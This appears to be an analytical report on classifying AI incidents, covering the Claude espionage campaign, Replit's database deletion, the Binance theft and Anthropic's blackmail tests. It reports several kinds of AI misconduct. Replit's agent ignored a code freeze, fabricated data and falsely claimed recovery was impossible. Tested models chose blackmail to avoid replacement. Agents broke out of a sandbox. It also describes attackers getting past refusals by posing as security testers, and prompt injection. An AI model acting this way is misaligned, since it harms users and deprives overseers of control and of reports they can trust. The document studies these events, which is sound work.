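A rule that broad could produce an enormous number of reports. If agents went out of bounds as often as in AISI's July tests (ten runs in 122), a test with 10,000 agents would produce about 820 near misses, and OpenAI's restarted tests were larger. Most of those reports would describe the same few weaknesses. A company that watched its agents closely would also file more reports than a careless competitor, so it might look more dangerous.

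To reduce the burden, Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies report most events periodically, in anonymous or combined form, and send only a short notice at first when a full report would distract staff from containing an incident. Officials would have to keep trade secrets confidential. Minimum standards for risk assessment would also matter, because a company that has to report only what its assessments find has a reason to assess less.

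Counting causes instead of agents would also help. A single report could cover hundreds of agents that exploit one weakness, and attempts that never left the laboratory could wait for a quarterly summary. Unauthorised access to somebody else's systems would need a prompt report, whatever the damage. The Code's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches is already close to this. A breach is probably the best existing trigger for an event like the one in July, because it is easier to establish than deception and usually comes to light sooner than the full harm.

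No reporting trigger works if the developer doesn't notice the incident. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after they discover it, but outside researchers found the activity on the German wiki and at RubyGems. A company that monitors its agents poorly will discover fewer incidents and so have fewer to report. OpenAI's proposal addresses this because it would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation. That requirement would be worth keeping even if legislators adopted a much broader definition of what to report.

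## An espionage campaign carried out largely by an AI model

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged suspicious use of its model Claude, and its staff investigated and found a spying operation. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which Anthropic published that November, attributed the operation with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company named GTG-1002. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions but gave no exact number.

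Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In a shorter public summary, it put human involvement at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". People chose the targets and decided when to move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, whether to use stolen credentials, and which data to take. In one example from the full report, the model worked on getting into a system for one to four hours, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step.

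### Why this is misuse

The campaign is misuse because people intended the harm and the model worked toward their aims. The model stayed within its orders, as far as Anthropic's account shows, and the operators could stop it by withholding approval. Its autonomy doesn't change the classification, because someone who approves only five steps can still have chosen the victim and what to steal.

Anthropic could stop the model too, by closing the group's accounts, but it needed time to find them. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, testified to Congress in December 2025. According to the transcript, the House Homeland Security Committee's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity, then spent ten more days mapping the operation and banning accounts.

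By Chin and colleagues' broad definition, Anthropic had lost control during that time, because it couldn't achieve its goal of keeping Claude out of such attacks. But it had lost control of what its customers did with Claude, while Claude itself was still taking instructions from people.

### Safeguards that failed and results that weren't real

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful work. The hackers got around that training by posing as security professionals running legitimate defensive tests, and by keeping the overall purpose out of individual requests. Recording the incident only as "misuse" rightly blames the hackers but omits the failure of a commercial product's safeguards. A developer can fix those safeguards, whereas American police are unlikely to arrest a foreign government's spies.

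In Google DeepMind's scheme, the model's part looks more like a mistake than misalignment, because the operators had misled it about the harm. One event can therefore involve both misuse by a person and a mistake by the system.

Stricter safeguards can also block defenders. At the December hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner suggested that a request to find weaknesses in a network should raise an immediate flag. Defenders make the same request every day, and filters of this kind later blocked Hugging Face's staff when they tried to analyse the July 2026 break-in.

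Claude also overstated its results. It claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check everything it reported. On its own, this would be a reliability problem, which Bengio and colleagues class as a malfunction. Here the malfunction helped the victims, and Anthropic describes it as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Making the model more truthful for ordinary customers will also make it more useful to future spies.

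An automated coder can easily record a malfunction that hindered an attack as one that helped it. The OECD monitor's entry *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025) correctly describes the event as misuse. But the entry's machine-written explanation for one news article lists "misuse and malfunction (hallucinations)" as helping to enable the attacks. Anyone searching the monitor for harmful malfunctions could find this article, although the hallucinations hindered the attackers.

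### How autonomous was it?

The figure of 80–90% is harder to interpret than it looks, because Anthropic applied it to different things. In the full report it is a share of "tactical operations", in the public summary it is a share of the campaign, and in Graham's written testimony it is a share of the campaign's tasks. It doesn't seem to be a share of time. In the example above, the person's two to ten minutes come to only about 3–4% of the total if the short and long estimates go together:

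2 ÷ (2 + 60) ≈ 3%, and 10 ÷ (10 + 240) = 4%

The human share would be higher if it counted the skilled work of building the software framework that directed Claude, which a measure of tactical work leaves out. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people had built the framework and that it was the hardest part of the whole system.

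Security researchers raised several objections. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that Anthropic had published no *indicators of compromise*, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same intruder has broken into their systems. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign but wrote that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had really accelerated, or how often people had to intervene. Experts quoted in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* thought the company had played down the human role.

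The AI researcher Yann LeCun accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to frighten people into supporting rules that would disadvantage freely available models, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that state spies who wanted secrecy would probably have built their own tool, and suggested that the hackers wanted Washington to notice.

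Klein conceded part of the argument, saying that the operation was "not fully automatic or fully agentic" and that one operator had used Claude to do what would otherwise have taken about ten people. He said Anthropic had shared the missing indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and other partners. That may have helped those partners defend themselves, but it didn't let independent researchers check the central claim. Anthropic's public summary also contained at least one error, which the company corrected the next day. It had first reported thousands of requests per second, when the attack had actually peaked at thousands of requests, often several per second.

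In December, Graham repeated the 80–90% estimate to Congress, but testified that the attack "still fundamentally required a human operator at various decision points" and had used no fundamentally new techniques. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues listed the campaign under malicious use and called its capabilities "semi-autonomous". They knew of no real attack that AI had carried out from start to finish. They relied on Anthropic's report, so their account doesn't independently confirm the 80–90% figure.

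Other evidence has made the estimate more plausible. At the hearing, the security investor Michael Coates cited a Stanford study in which an AI agent outperformed nine of ten professional testers on a live network. In the study, 82% of the agent's findings were valid, and the false ones resemble Claude's tendency to overstate results.

Models also did much of the attackers' work in the JADEPUFFER extortion and the ransomware gang's break-ins, both disclosed in 2026, though analysts disagree about how far a person directed JADEPUFFER. The Hugging Face break-in, disclosed the same year, is stronger evidence of what agents can do, because the agents there got deep into a company's live systems without asking anyone's permission.

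All of these cases involve other agents, and some involve newer models. They show that a campaign like GTG-1002's is feasible, but not how much of the work its operators did in September 2025. Malpedia, a library of malicious software, links Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse to 37 of the company's codes for threat groups, but the codes don't show how much work a model did either.

The dispute over how much of the work the AI did doesn't change the classification as misuse. If the sceptics are right, people did more of the work than Anthropic thinks, and the case for misuse is even clearer. The dispute matters more for estimates of the threat, because a group that needs one operator where it used to need ten can attack many more organisations.

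### From "autonomous" to "without any human involvement"

Anthropic's own wording made misunderstanding more likely. The summary at the front of its report described a cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale", but the report did not detail the human approvals until several pages later. Some journalists kept the qualification. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic did not think fully autonomous attacks had arrived, and AFP's *Anthropic says Chinese state hackers deployed AI for autonomous attacks* (2025) used "largely autonomously" in the text, though not in the headline.

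Two US senators, Hassan and Ernst (2025), went further, writing to the national cyber director that Claude had executed 80 to 90 percent of the operation "without any human involvement". This is the clearest case of an official account turning "autonomous" into something close to "out of control". Anthropic had described people supervising the model and approving its most important steps, but the senators left people out of most of the operation. A coder who saw only that sentence could reasonably file the event as loss of control. Yet in the previous paragraph of their letter, the senators had written that Chinese hackers "directed" the system, so they plainly understood that somebody was behind it.

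The word "oversight" can mislead in the same way. The operators reviewed Claude's work at the points they cared about, and it was Anthropic's oversight that failed, for a few weeks. The Decoder described an attack with "almost no human oversight", which could make it sound like loss of control, because several definitions of that term depend on a failure of oversight.

Another mistake was to think that the hackers had broken into Claude. UPI's *Chinese hackers hijack Anthropic AI in 1st 'large scale' cyberattack* (2025) reported that they had "seize[d] control" of the model. That phrase would fit an outsider who hijacks a legitimate user's assistant, but GTG-1002 was using its own accounts. The House Homeland Security Committee's press release *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) described an attack "against the U.S. company", which makes Anthropic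 sound like the target.

The confusion lasted into the hearing. Representative Morgan Luttrell asked whether the attackers might still be "sleeping inside the program", watching Anthropic repair it. Graham had to explain that nobody had infiltrated Anthropic. The company needed a faster way to recognise hostile customers, whereas an infiltration would have required it to search its own systems for the intruder.

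The AI Incident Database's *GTG-1002* page avoids most of these problems by recording each party's role. Incident 1263 lists the hacking group as deployer and Anthropic as developer, even though its title contains the words "Autonomous Cyber Espionage". The entry for the Hugging Face break-in lists OpenAI as both. The deployer field isn't a substitute for intent, but investigators can use it to see whose instructions to look for. Counts based on the field can still be too high, because the database lists the 2025 attackers as deployer under three different names.

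### The same intrusion without orders

Suppose that nobody had asked for these intrusions, and that agents in a company's test had instead escaped, chosen the same targets themselves, and broken into them at the same speed and with the same tools. This is roughly what happened at Hugging Face, where one of OpenAI's models "broke out of the sandbox" (its isolated test environment), as Senator Maria Cantwell put it (Cantwell, 2026).

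The victims would have much the same repairs to make, but the cause would be different. To tell an intrusion someone ordered from one nobody ordered, an investigator needs to know who ran the agents, who chose the targets, whether anyone approved the crucial steps, and what the operator did on learning of the intrusion. The table compares the evidence in each case. The entries for the intrusion nobody ordered are what an investigator might expect to find, based partly on the Hugging Face case.

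| Evidence | Ordered intrusion | Unordered intrusion | Can the victim see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Faster than a person could work | The same | Yes |
| Tools | Common security tools | The same | Yes |
| Data taken | Whatever the operators wanted | Whatever helps with the agents' task | Mostly, but not the reason |
| Pauses | Possible gaps while a person decides | No need to wait for approval | Partly |
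| Choice of target | A person named it | The agents found it | No |
| Approvals | A person authorised the crucial steps | Nobody did | No |
| Operator's response | Continues or hides the attack | Stops the agents | Not unless the operator comes forward |

Anthropic argued that the rate of requests proved an autonomous model was at work. The rate may well show that no person was typing each command, but it doesn't show whether a person had ordered the campaign.

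The working pattern is slightly better evidence. According to Klein, GTG-1002 mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared inactive during a Chinese holiday. Graham added that the operators took lunch breaks. Anthropic used these details to help identify the group. The details also suggest that people were supervising the work, but a company's test agents might also be busiest when its staff are at work. A single victim would see only its own part of the pattern, whereas Anthropic could compare activity across about 30 targets.

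Klein said the full list of targets closely matched what China's Ministry of State Security would have wanted. A targeted chemical company couldn't have discovered that from its own records either. Victims would have to share information with each other or hear from someone who could see the whole campaign.

GTG-1002 told Claude that the work was defensive security, so an investigator who read only those instructions might conclude that a genuine test had exceeded its limits and classify deliberate espionage as an accident. The victim can say whether it hired anyone to test its network. If it didn't, the investigator still has to find out whether the supposed security firm exists and who paid for the accounts.

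Most of the decisive evidence is therefore in the records of the developer or the operator. Anthropic notified affected organisations in 2025, and OpenAI told Hugging Face about its own agents in July 2026. But a developer can notify victims only if the attackers use its service or the agents are its own. If a state group ran a freely available model on its own computers, no outside company would have a record of the group's instructions, and the victims might never learn whether anyone had ordered the attack.

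## Deleted databases and hijacked assistants

The spies who used Claude in 2025 gave it orders through their own accounts, and those orders explain most of what it did. An incident is harder to classify when the AI system's owner means no harm. In July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit deleted a live database after its user had told it to change nothing. In October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, partly by using one of the exchange's own AI tools. Someone intended harm only in the Binance case, but in both cases an AI system was involved in something its owner would have forbidden.

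### A deletion during a code freeze

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. In July 2025 he tried *vibe coding*, in which a person describes a program in ordinary language and an AI agent writes it. He used Replit's agent and had problems with it well before the deletion. According to Tom's Hardware, Lemkin was soon complaining of "rogue changes, lies, code overwrites, and making up fake data", though he still sounded positive at the end of the eighth day.

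On the ninth day, he found that the agent had deleted the live database during a "code and action freeze", when it was supposed to leave live systems alone. Fortune (2025) reported that this wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It wasn't the first lapse. Lemkin wrote that the agent had been "constantly ignoring code freezes", in a post reproduced in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database*.

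When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had "panicked" and called the deletion a "catastrophic failure of judgment", according to the San Francisco news site SFist (2025). It admitted disregarding an order to show him every change before making it. It also falsely told him that recovery was impossible. The Stack, a technology publication, pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback feature that also reverses database changes. Lemkin seems to have believed the agent at first, but he ran the rollback and got his data back, according to the software blogger Jack Vanlightly.

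Replit's chief executive apologised. Geeks Around Globe lists the company's fixes as separating databases, so that an agent's experiments don't touch live data, and making rollback safer.

The popular claim that the agent panicked should be treated with caution. When a user asks a language model to explain a mistake, the model produces a plausible explanation that may have little to do with what led to the action. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) warn in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that even the reasoning a model writes out before acting doesn't always match what drives its output. This agent had also just been wrong about the rollback, which was much easier to check than its own motives.

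SFist reported that the agent tried to hide the deletion by fabricating reports and user data. But Lemkin had complained about fake data days before the deletion, so at least some of the fabrication can't have been meant to hide it. The summary on the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page lists fabricated test results, fake data and the false claim about rollback, without linking them to a motive. Falsifying records to hide damage is evidence of misalignment, but an agent that makes things up throughout a project may just be unreliable.

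### Accident or small loss of control?

The case for calling the deletion an accident is that people's choices made it possible. The agent had permission to delete live records, which it didn't need for building Lemkin's prototype. Replit had not separated test data from live data. The freeze evidently didn't block anything, so it was only an instruction to the agent. Lemkin also kept working with live data after the agent had ignored earlier freezes. The label "accident" is accurate only if the incident record includes these choices.

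The argument for classifying this as loss of control is that Lemkin repeatedly gave the agent a clear instruction and it disobeyed. The incident would count under a literal reading of the EU Code, since he could not reliably direct the agent. Stix and colleagues would call it a deviation, because he could stop the agent at any time and the harm was small. The false claim about rollback comes closest to something more serious, because if Lemkin had believed it, the loss might have become permanent without the agent resisting anyone.

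I would file it as an accident and record the disregarded instruction beside it.

The main reason is that the remedy, separate databases, protects live data whether the agent overlooked the freeze or noticed it and went ahead. Separate databases would do less against agents that look for a way round a barrier, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that Replit's agent got round one.

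A few days later, Vanlightly came across a case in which Google's Gemini CLI, another coding agent, deleted the files of a user who was only trying it out. There is even less reason to call this a loss of control. Vanlightly mentions no instruction to leave the files alone, and without one the deletion looks like an ordinary accident.

In a case from August 2026, the Canadian company Coinkite had used AI tools to review the built-in software of its Coldcard bitcoin wallets. The tools missed a critical flaw, which thieves exploited to steal more than $100 million. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Review Fails to Detect Vulnerability, Enabling $100 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026) treats the failed review as the reason to record the event. That is defensible, but the label "AI failure" alone omits the thieves, while "misuse" alone would lead readers to assume wrongly that the thieves had used AI.

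### The AI tool in the Binance theft

The attackers who stole from Binance used one of the company's own AI tools. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's incident report of 3 November. The attackers spent five months getting into employees' computers through tampered software and a sham job interview. On 20 October, they used a compromised computer and an internal AI tool to gain control of two developers' systems. They carried out the theft nine days later. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it.

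This case involves attackers who intended harm, an operator who didn't, and a system that served the attackers instead of the operator. The usual questions are written as if there were only one operator. From Binance's side, the tool's use was unauthorised and the company had lost control of it, even though the tool may have done exactly what the attackers asked.

The published accounts don't explain how the attackers used the tool. They may have used an employee's access to give it ordinary commands, in which case the tool worked as designed but for an unauthorized user. Or they may have planted instructions in material that it read, a technique called *prompt injection*, and the tool failed to distinguish those instructions from its owner's.

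News reports did not settle this. Landymore's *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (2026) referred to "a hijacked AI tool", which suggests that the attackers changed what the tool was doing. Makhana Mornings' *Binance incident report* (2026) used the phrase "misuse of an internal AI tool", which fits either possibility, and added that Binance had not established that an autonomous AI planned or carried out the theft.

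Landymore also blamed employees' vibe coding in his headline, but by his own account, an engineer looking for an AI coding tool had downloaded tampered software instead. No AI-written code caused that breach.

The filing date can also affect how a case is classified. The first statement in Binance's *Security Incident Update*, on 30 October, attributed the theft to a compromised laptop and did not mention an AI tool. Anyone who filed the case that day would have recorded an ordinary cyber theft and probably left it out of an AI database.

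### Misuse, security breach or malfunction?

Calling the attack "misuse" correctly describes the attackers' intent and directs attention to catching them. But AI developers usually fight misuse by looking for suspicious customers, as Anthropic did with the spies. In this case the customer was Binance, a legitimate user, and closing its account would have punished the victim.

"Security breach" describes most of the campaign better. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the other steps were all classic techniques and that "none of it required a model". To Segal, the new element was that the victim had AI. Binance's response was also conventional. It rebuilt systems and withdrew credentials linked to the affected engineers, according to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI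 tool used* (Cabral, 2026). But the label gives nobody a reason to ask why an internal AI tool could help someone reach developers' computers.

"Malfunction" fits only if the tool did something its design should have prevented. EchoLeak, a flaw researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, is a clearer example. A malicious email could make the assistant reveal private data without its user's knowledge, and Microsoft fixed the flaw. CAISI's category for hostile data that hijacks an agent fits EchoLeak well. That category wouldn't fit Binance if the attackers had simply used an employee's access.

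The choice also affects totals. If a database counted the whole $6.3 billion as a loss from AI misuse, this one theft would add about seven times the $893 million that the FBI attributed to AI-related scams in a year. But the attackers might have reached the same two computers without the tool. "Contributing factor", one of the boxes on the OECD's reporting form, is a safer description until Binance or an independent reviewer explains what the tool did.

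### The evidence that would decide it

Ezell and colleagues offer a way to investigate such cases without choosing a label first. They borrow from aviation and other high-risk industries, where investigators trace a chain of causes from an organisation's practices to the final error. For AI agents, they look for three kinds of cause:

- *System factors* come from how people built the agent. They include its training, its standing instructions and its *scaffolding*, the software that passes information to the model and carries out its commands.
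- *Contextual factors* come from the situation, such as an unclear task, excessive access to tools or a malicious email.
- *Cognitive errors* are visible failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out an action. The term doesn't imply that an agent has a human-like mind.

One event can involve all three. In EchoLeak, an attacker could place a malicious request in an inbox, the scaffolding failed to filter it out, and the model either mistook it for a legitimate instruction or recognised it as malicious and complied anyway. Ezell and colleagues could not tell which the model had done, because the public advisories left out the details.

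To find out, investigators would need activity logs, documentation of the system and its recent changes, and information about the tools the agent could use. The table applies that list to the two main cases.

| Evidence | Replit deletion | Binance's AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Was the freeze still in the text that the model received? | Who gave the commands, and through whose account? |
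| Written reasoning | Did the model mention the freeze before the deletion? | Did the model treat planted text as an order? |
| Record of actions | Did the agent invent data before or after the deletion? | What did the tool do, and what did the attackers do themselves? |
| Permissions | Who gave the agent power over live data? | Could the tool reach more than its job required? |
| Change logs | Had an update altered how the agent handled freezes? | Had anyone tampered with the tool? |

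At Replit, the deletion would point to a reliability fault if the instruction to freeze changes had dropped out of the model's input. If the model had written that a freeze was in force and then deleted the database, that would be evidence of misalignment. At Binance, knowing which account issued each command would help distinguish stolen access from prompt injection.

Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept logs of customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI let some approved customers opt out of storage entirely. Binance published its report 14 days after the attackers used the AI tool, so a 30-day log would still have existed. The log might have been deleted by then if the thieves had waited until December to take the money.

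Logs can also contain private conversations and trade secrets, so they rarely appear in public databases. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting redacted logs in incident reports and keeping complete ones for investigators who ask.

Employees may also hold back evidence. Segal points out that someone who ran a malicious file during a job interview can't report it without admitting to job-hunting. He had no information that this happened at Binance, but he recommends that companies promise in advance not to punish employees who make such reports.

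The framework explains an agent's behaviour better than a person's intent, which is a gap for this purpose. It treats an attacker mainly as a hazard in the agent's surroundings. Investigators could identify every fault in Binance's tool and still need the police to establish who used it and why.

### Recording the mechanism and the agent's role separately

*The Agent Incident Registry* puts several of these distinctions into separate fields. Its analysis covers 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. One field records how the event was triggered, with options that include prompt injection, misuse and autonomous action with no adversary. Another records the AI system's part in it:

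| Role | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted | 380 | 124 |
| The AI system was the target | 69 | 29 |
| A person acted on its output | 36 | 31 |
| Someone only prompted a response | 2 | 0 |

A third field records how autonomously the agent acted in the event, regardless of how its maker advertised it. Replit's agent counts as "semi-autonomous" because it ran several consequential commands without approval for each one, but within a task that Lemkin had given it. EchoLeak is classified one level lower, as "assistant", because the user had started the interaction. A bot that chose and published posts in a continuous loop counts as "fully autonomous", though none of these levels implies that anyone lost control.

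The Binance theft came after the registry's cut-off, but to classify it under the registry's fields, a coder would need to know whether the tool itself took over the developers' systems or only gave the attackers information that they then used. The first would count as an action by the agent, and the second as a person acting on its output. The registry also tags records with OWASP's security categories and allows several per record. "Agent Goal Hijack" would fit planted instructions, and "Identity and Privilege Abuse" would fit stolen access.

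Its curators flagged the AI system's role as debatable in 113 of the 487 records. Among events in which the agent acted, 33% involved real harm, though that share could be from 27% to 42% depending on how the debatable cases are assigned.

The autonomy field is easy to misread because records at different levels come from different mixes of sources. Among generative systems that acted, 8% of the records for assistants involved real harm, compared with 54% of those for fully autonomous systems. Much of that difference arises because most of the assistant records are security flaws made public through responsible disclosure, and such flaws rarely involve real harm. When the registry's compilers adjusted the whole catalogue to give each level the same mix of sources, the shares were 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous systems.

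More practically, the trigger field helps identify failures that security tests miss. The registry contains 92 failures that, like Replit's, involved no adversary, and 87 of them did real harm. InjecAgent, a published set of 1,054 security tests for agents, doesn't cover such failures because every test involves an attacker's instructions. An agent could pass all of them and still delete a company's database with no attacker involved.

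The registry has its own weaknesses. One curator made or settled the initial labels, and the second reviewer could see them, so nobody has measured how often two people labelling independently would agree. The compilers also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

The registry's largest gaps are in the evidence that Ezell and colleagues ask for. In 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't show how the safeguards performed. The field for an agent's access to tools is "unknown" in every record, including Replit's, where that access largely explains how the agent could delete the database. The registry also doesn't have enough information to code whether harm was reversible, so it describes the Replit case as "real data loss" even though Lemkin got his data back.

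## Test results counted as incidents

Some widely cited AI "incidents" were test results with no real victim, unlike the case in which Replit's agent deleted a real customer's database. In the best-known example, from May 2025, Anthropic reported that its new model Claude Opus 4 would often blackmail an engineer to stop a company from replacing it. Anthropic's testers had made up the engineer, the company and the secret used for the blackmail. Before the end of the year, researchers were listing such results beside real frauds and deepfakes.

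### The blackmail experiments

Anthropic cast Claude as an assistant at a fictional company and let it read emails implying that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the change was having an affair. The testers also told Claude to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. HuffPost's *Amazon-Backed AI Model Would Try To Blackmail Engineers* (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model's "only options were blackmail or accepting its replacement". Claude chose blackmail 84% of the time, according to The Decoder. Anthropic noted that Claude strongly preferred ethical ways of preserving itself, but the testers had deliberately ruled these out.

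In June, Anthropic published a larger study by Aengus Lynch and co-authors, who tested 16 models from several developers. In one scenario, an AI agent discovered an executive's affair and a plan to replace the agent. The highest blackmail rate comes from Nolan (2025), *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, and the other rates below come from Dataconomy (2025) and the news site iAfrica.

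| Model | Developer | Blackmail rate | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% | Main |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 95% | Main |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% | Main |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% | Main |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% | Main |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 12% | Adapted |
| o3 | OpenAI | 9% | Adapted |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | 1% | Adapted |

The researchers left o3 and o4-mini out of the main results because these models had misunderstood the original prompts, so their low rates aren't directly comparable with the other models' rates. But Dataconomy called DeepSeek-R1's 79% the lowest rate among the tested models, which made the behaviour look more uniform than it was.

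In a more extreme scenario, most models were willing to let the executive die. Anthropic called that set-up "extremely contrived" and did not think anyone would deploy current models that way. Lynch and co-authors reported seeing no evidence of such behaviour in real deployments. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Willison highlights their warning that the prompts were artificial and their finding that Claude blackmailed more often when it stated that the situation was real.

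### How "would" became "did"

HuffPost kept the word "would" in its headline, but The Decoder's headline reported that Claude had blackmailed an engineer, as if it had really happened. Fortune (2025) also put the threat in its headline and explained below it that the scenario was fictional. All of the articles made clear that it was a test, but many people see only the headline.

SmarterArticles' *When AI Blackmail Goes Viral* reports that the result caused renewed alarm nine months later, when a video clip of Anthropic's UK policy chief, Daisy McGregor, spread online. In May 2026, MEXC's *Claude Opus 4 Attempted Engineer Blackmail During Testing* reported that the model had tried to blackmail "Anthropic engineers", although the target in the test was a fictional character. It also reported that Anthropic had fixed the behaviour in newer models. The fix dates from Claude Haiku 4.5, released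 in October 2025, so the finding no longer applied to Anthropic's newest models when the clip spread.

Researchers can make the same mistake. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Wei and Heim, opens with a list of "high-profile cases of harm" that includes a $25.6 million scam, help with planning explosives attacks, explicit deepfakes, deleted company code and election disinformation. The list also includes the statement that AI systems have "been demonstrated to be capable of blackmail and deception", citing Lynch and co-authors. That statement is accurate, but it describes a capability and doesn't belong in a list of harms. Anyone counting from this list would find six kinds of harm instead of five.

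Wei and Heim call hazards "issues" and keep them separate from incidents. By their own definitions, the blackmail result should have been counted as an issue, because there was no real engineer for the model to harm.

### What a test can establish

The result was new because models wrote a blackmail threat without being asked, which is evidence of propensity. Describing them as "capable of blackmail" misses this, since chatbots have been able to write threatening letters for years.

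Anthropic reported a more important capability at the same launch. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that internal tests had shown Claude Opus 4 could teach people to produce biological weapons. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) makes clear that the model's strict "Level 3" safety rating was largely about weapons. A reader who sees both findings in one article could easily assume that the rating was a response to the blackmail. The remedies also differ. A developer can block dangerous answers about weapons, but to stop unprompted threats it has to change the model's training or limit what the model can do.

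| Finding | Example | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Claude Opus 4 could teach people to produce biological weapons | The model could help someone who got past its safeguards | Whether anyone has tried, or whether the model would act unprompted |
| Propensity under test | Models blackmailed a fictional executive | Models sometimes do this in the conditions tested | How often those conditions arise in use |
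| Incident | Replit's agent deleted a live database | The harm happened to a real user | How often it will happen again |

A blackmail rate from a test is not the chance that an assistant will blackmail its owner. That chance also depends on how often a similar situation arises:

P(blackmail in use) = P(situation arises) × P(blackmail, given the situation)

The experiments estimate only how often a model resorts to blackmail once it is in the test situation, and only for the prompts the testers wrote. Nobody has measured how often that situation arises in practice. Suppose, for illustration, that one agent task in ten million combined a threat of replacement, a damaging secret and no acceptable way out. In 100 million tasks, this would happen about ten times, so a model with a 96% blackmail rate would produce about ten cases and a model with a 9% rate about one. If the situation arose only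 once in a billion tasks, neither model would be likely to produce any cases in 100 million.

### How databases classify test results

OECD's *AI Models Defy Shutdown* (2025), an entry in the OECD's monitor, correctly labels the first blackmail test a hazard, along with experiments in which OpenAI models ignored shutdown commands. However, the entry also lists psychological and reputational harm and names workers as an affected group. A count of AI events that affected workers would therefore include this test, even though the engineer in it was fictional. A later entry, OECD's *Anthropic Finds Claude AI Can Engage in Deceptive and Harmful Behaviors* (2026), is better. It labels simulations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 a hazard and lists no harm types or affected groups.

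The AI Incident Database holds HuffPost's article about the first test, but it doesn't necessarily count the test as an incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines a "report" as a source document, which editors can file under an incident or an issue. The guide normally excludes model failures that stay inside testing, and it accepts near misses only if something outside the system prevented the harm. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power would count, but one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually wouldn't. The blackmail test doesn't appear to qualify as a near miss, because there was no harm to prevent.

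METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. Eighteen came from METR's own capability tests, 24 from public documents and two from companies that shared them anonymously. METR leaves out misbehaviour in tests designed to provoke it, much as California's SB 53 leaves out deception in such tests. The list therefore excludes the blackmail experiments but can include an agent that cheats on an ordinary programming test.

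This distinction is useful because testers learn something different when they haven't designed a test to provoke misbehavior. But METR's list records disobedience rather than harm, so its 44 cases don't belong in a count of harmful incidents. The list can't be used to calculate a rate either, because METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its tests and chose the cases it considered most interesting.

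### Do staged results inflate the record?

Anthropic's disclosure of the first test drew a backlash on social media, and Fortune (2025) reported that some critics thought it would make users distrust the model. A more serious objection to counting test results as incidents is that researchers can produce as many staged cases as they like. If they ran the main test another 100 times on Claude Opus 4, they would expect about 96 more cases of blackmail, none of which would make anyone outside the laboratory less safe.

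Staged tests can also miss behaviour that later causes trouble. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of real intrusions by its models during cybersecurity tests, and admitted that its checks before release had not revealed misalignment that severe. Anthropic then simulated a similar situation, in which Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world.

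Defenders of publishing such results worry about how companies will respond if disclosure brings only bad headlines. In a comment reproduced in thezvi's *Claude 4 You*, the AI policy researcher David Manheim imagined that only one car company publicly tracked how many people its cars killed or injured. That company would look "monstrously unsafe" but would also have the clearest incentive to reduce the number.

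Waiting for real harm also has drawbacks. Governments that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm, while those that act too early may entrench measures that don't work. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. A hospital that recorded only injuries would have missed most of these incidents.

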